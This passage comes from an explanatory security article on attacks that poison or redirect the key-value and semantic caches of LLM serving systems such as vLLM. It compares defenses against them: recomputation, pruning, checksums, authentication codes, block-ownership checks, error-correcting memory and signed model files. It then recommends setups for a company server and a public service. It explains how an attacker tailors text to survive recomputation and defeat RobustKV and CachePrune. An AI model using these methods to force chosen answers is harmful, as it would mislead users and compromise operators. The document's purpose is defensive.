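An operator can't judge from accuracy how many tokens to recompute. In a separate test with CacheBlend's rule, recomputing 30% of the reused tokens brought accuracy to 72%, almost the same as the 73% without any reuse, but the attack still succeeded in 73% of cases. Recomputing more tokens improved only security, and the rules designed for accuracy were not the best for that. With half the tokens recomputed, the attack succeeded in 49% of cases under EPIC's rule and 31% when the tokens were chosen at random.

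Recomputation still lowers the attack's success rate more than reusing less of the prompt does. When the server reused 30% of the context and recomputed half of that portion, 15% of the context kept its old state and the attack succeeded in 39% of cases on average. When the server reused 20% and recomputed a tenth of that portion, 18% of the context kept its old state, but the attack succeeded in 78% of cases on average. Zhang and colleagues explain that recomputation refreshes more of the influential entries, whereas a smaller reused portion may still contain many of them.

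### Why an attacker can prepare for recomputation

The attacker can include the server's recomputation when searching for a text on a local model. Suppose that one candidate text moves the answer's score by 10 points, entirely through two cache entries, and another moves it by 6 points, spread evenly over ten entries. An ordinary search would select the first text. But if the server recomputes the two entries that changed most, the first text loses all its effect while the second keeps 4.8 points, so a search that includes recomputation would select the second.

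Zhang and colleagues found that simulating 10% recomputation during the search raised the attack's success rate by up to 19%. The simulation helped even when the server used a different rule or recomputed a different share, so keeping these settings secret offers limited protection. They report the results for 80% recomputation without describing an attacker who had prepared for it, so the 11.5% and 13% may be lower than a determined attacker could achieve.

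### Pruning and compression

Removing entries from the cache helped much less than recomputing them. Zhang and colleagues tried RobustKV, a jailbreak defense that removes entries with low attention scores, and CachePrune, a prompt injection defense that removes entries linked to sensitive neurons. Even with half the cache removed, the attack produced its target in 79% of cases.

RobustKV fails because the contaminated entries receive a lot of attention, so it keeps them. CachePrune looks for activity in particular neurons, but the attack produces different entries for each question and answer, and need not affect those neurons.

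Cache compression has the same weakness as RobustKV. It saves memory by keeping the entries that matter most to the output, and those include the attacker's. The average targeted success rate was still 97% across several compression methods, so compression offers little protection against HijackKV, though an operator may have other good reasons to use it.

Zhang and colleagues suggest combining the two ideas by recomputing the most influential entries and compressing the irrelevant ones, so that most of the remaining cache comes from the user's own request. They did not test this combination.

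### Checksums and authentication codes

The block checksums that Yamamoto and Matsuura tested took about 100 lines of code in vLLM. If a block's checksum no longer matches at a cache hit, the server discards the block and recomputes it.

A flip can still affect one batch of requests if it occurs in the short gap after the check but before the model reads the block. The next check finds the flip, so the damage is limited to that batch instead of growing for as long as the block stays in the cache.

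They measured no slowdown, but they processed one request at a time on a machine whose main processor and graphics processor share memory. On most servers, each check would copy the block between two separate memories. A block takes about 2.25 MiB in Qwen3-8B, so a 2,000-token prefix with 125 blocks takes about 281 MiB. At an assumed transfer rate of 25 GB per second, copying it would take about 12 milliseconds. At 50 requests per second, these copies would occupy the connection more than half the time. Computing the checksum on the graphics processor should reduce this copying and would also narrow the gap.

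A plain checksum isn't enough for caches on disk or in transit, because an attacker who can replace an entry may be able to replace its checksum too. An authentication code solves this because computing it requires a secret key. The code should also cover the entry's cache key and the model version. Otherwise, an attacker could overwrite one entry with a copy of another genuine entry and its valid code.

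The operator should also protect the connection. vLLM's *Security* documentation warns that communication between servers, including cache transfers, is insecure by default and needs an isolated network. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-47277* describes a flaw in one of vLLM's transfer methods that allowed unauthorized access to KV caches over the network. Red Hat rated the flaw moderate, partly because its products keep these servers on an isolated network by default.

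### Checking which request owns a block

A checksum or authentication code that only verifies that a block is intact does not stop BlockJack, because the redirected request reads an intact block. The server has to check that the block belongs to the request.

vLLM's developers, who had declined the checksum patch, confirmed BlockJack as a vulnerability in September 2026. They have proposed a patch that validates the assignment of blocks. Wang and colleagues tested it and found it effective, though the check adds work while the model is answering. Operators should find out whether their version includes it.

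*KVGuard* (2026) describes a broader checker that records which requests may use each block. It increased the time per output token by 3.0% on vLLM and 7.4% on SGLang. Its developers intended it for testing and debugging, and it covered all 29 past cache bugs they collected from the two programs. The checker should in principle also detect a redirected read, unless the fault damages the checker's records too.

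### Error-correcting and encrypted memory

Error-correcting memory can repair a flipped bit in a cached vector or a block table before any software reads it. According to Yamamoto and Matsuura, it corrects one flipped bit in a group and detects two, but three or more can defeat it. They add that graphics processors with GDDR memory often leave it off by default and let tenants disable it. The operator should turn it on, prevent tenants from changing it, and measure the loss of speed and memory on the actual hardware.

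Encrypted memory mainly protects against someone who reads or copies memory from outside the serving program. It doesn't protect against the program or malicious code running inside it, because both see the decrypted values. It also doesn't necessarily stop bit flips. With some kinds of encryption, a flip in the encrypted data scrambles a whole group of numbers, so the attacker can't choose the new values but can still ruin the answer. Detecting the change also requires an integrity check.

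### Signed files and closed interfaces

A signature lets the server confirm that model files come from a particular publisher and have not changed since the publisher signed them. It should cover the whole package, not just the weights. To check it, the server reads every file once at startup, which takes about 16 seconds for a 16 GB model at 1 GB per second.

This check can miss files that the server creates for itself. According to vLLM's documentation, the program loads the contents of its cache directories without verifying their integrity, and some cache formats can run arbitrary code. An operator who signs the model but leaves these directories open to other users has protected only part of what the server loads. Signatures, like file hashes, don't detect hooks added after startup, so the operator also has to limit who can change the running program.

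Interfaces that accept embeddings or steering vectors should be off unless a customer needs them. vLLM limits the size of embeddings that clients send, but the limit protects against running out of memory, not against hostile vectors, which can be quite small. If the operator needs the interface, only named accounts should have access, and their requests should not share a cache with anyone else's. The main drawback of closing these interfaces is losing their features.

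### Protections for each attack route

| Attack route | What stops it | What only reduces it | What does not help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another user's text in a passage's cache | No sharing between users, keys that cover all earlier text, or encoding passages alone | Recomputation | Checksums, pruning, compression |
| Hash collision | Cryptographic keys, or comparing the tokens | Secret salts with a weak hash | Checksums |
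| Planted answer in a semantic cache | A separate cache for each user | Comparing the opening of a fresh answer | Salts that apply only to the KV cache |
| Bit flip in cached vectors | Block checksums, apart from a short gap | Error-correcting memory, and less sharing, which limits the number of victims | Strong cache keys, signed files |
| Redirected block table | Checking which request owns each block | Error-correcting memory | Salts, strong cache keys, block checksums |
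| Replaced cache on disk or in transit | Authentication codes tied to the cache key | An isolated network and restricted storage | Plain checksums that the attacker can also replace |
| Altered model files | Signatures on the whole package | Checking only the weights | Every cache protection |
| Hook in the running program | Preventing unauthorized code changes | Logging active hooks | Signed model files |
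| Vectors sent by a client | Closing the interface | Allowing only named accounts | Limits on size |

### A server for one company

Suppose a company runs an open 34-billion-parameter model on its own machines, and its 1,000 employees use it to ask questions about 200 internal documents. Outsiders can't send requests, but an employee might want to mislead a colleague, and an intruder might gain access to the storage.

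Full isolation between employees would be wasteful, because they use the same documents. The company can encode each document on its own and let only the team that maintains the documents start the encoding. If each document has 4,000 tokens, encoding it takes about three seconds on the hardware in the CacheBlend tests. Encoding all 200 takes about ten minutes, and the company has to do it again when it changes the model.

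Before adopting this, the company should test accuracy on its own questions, especially ones that need two documents. If accuracy is too low, it can switch to exact prefix caching and put the most common document directly after the system prompt, so that requests about that document still use the cache.

The company should also use SHA-256 keys, sign the model package, isolate the network between servers and add authentication codes to caches on disk. Since no other company runs programs on these machines, error-correcting memory is probably enough against bit flips, and the company can do without a checksum on every block.

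### A public service with many customers

A public service has to assume that some customers are attackers. It should turn off position-independent reuse between customers, because too many attacks still succeed even with compute-heavy recomputation. Exact prefix caching with SHA-256 keys blocks the attacks that need only an ordinary account and specially written text.

With such keys, salts add little protection against a hijack through text. They mainly protect privacy against timing attacks and reduce the number of victims if someone corrupts a block. They can take up a lot of memory when every customer uses the same long system prompt. In a model built like Llama 3.1 70B, a 2,000-token prompt takes about 625 MiB of cache. One shared copy fits easily, but separate copies for 500 active customers take about 305 GiB.

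A reasonable compromise is to share the cache only for the service's own system prompt and salt everything after it. vLLM's single salt can't do this because it applies from the first block, so the service would need to change the code. If that is too much work, it should start with a salt for each customer and measure the effect on performance. CacheSolidarity is an alternative if the service cares mainly about timing leaks and accepts that a few prompts remain exposed.

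The service should also keep customers' own programs off the graphics processors that run the model, since a Rowhammer attacker has to run code on the same hardware. If it rents shared processors and can't guarantee this, it needs error-correcting memory, block checksums and the ownership check. Any semantic cache should be separate for each customer.
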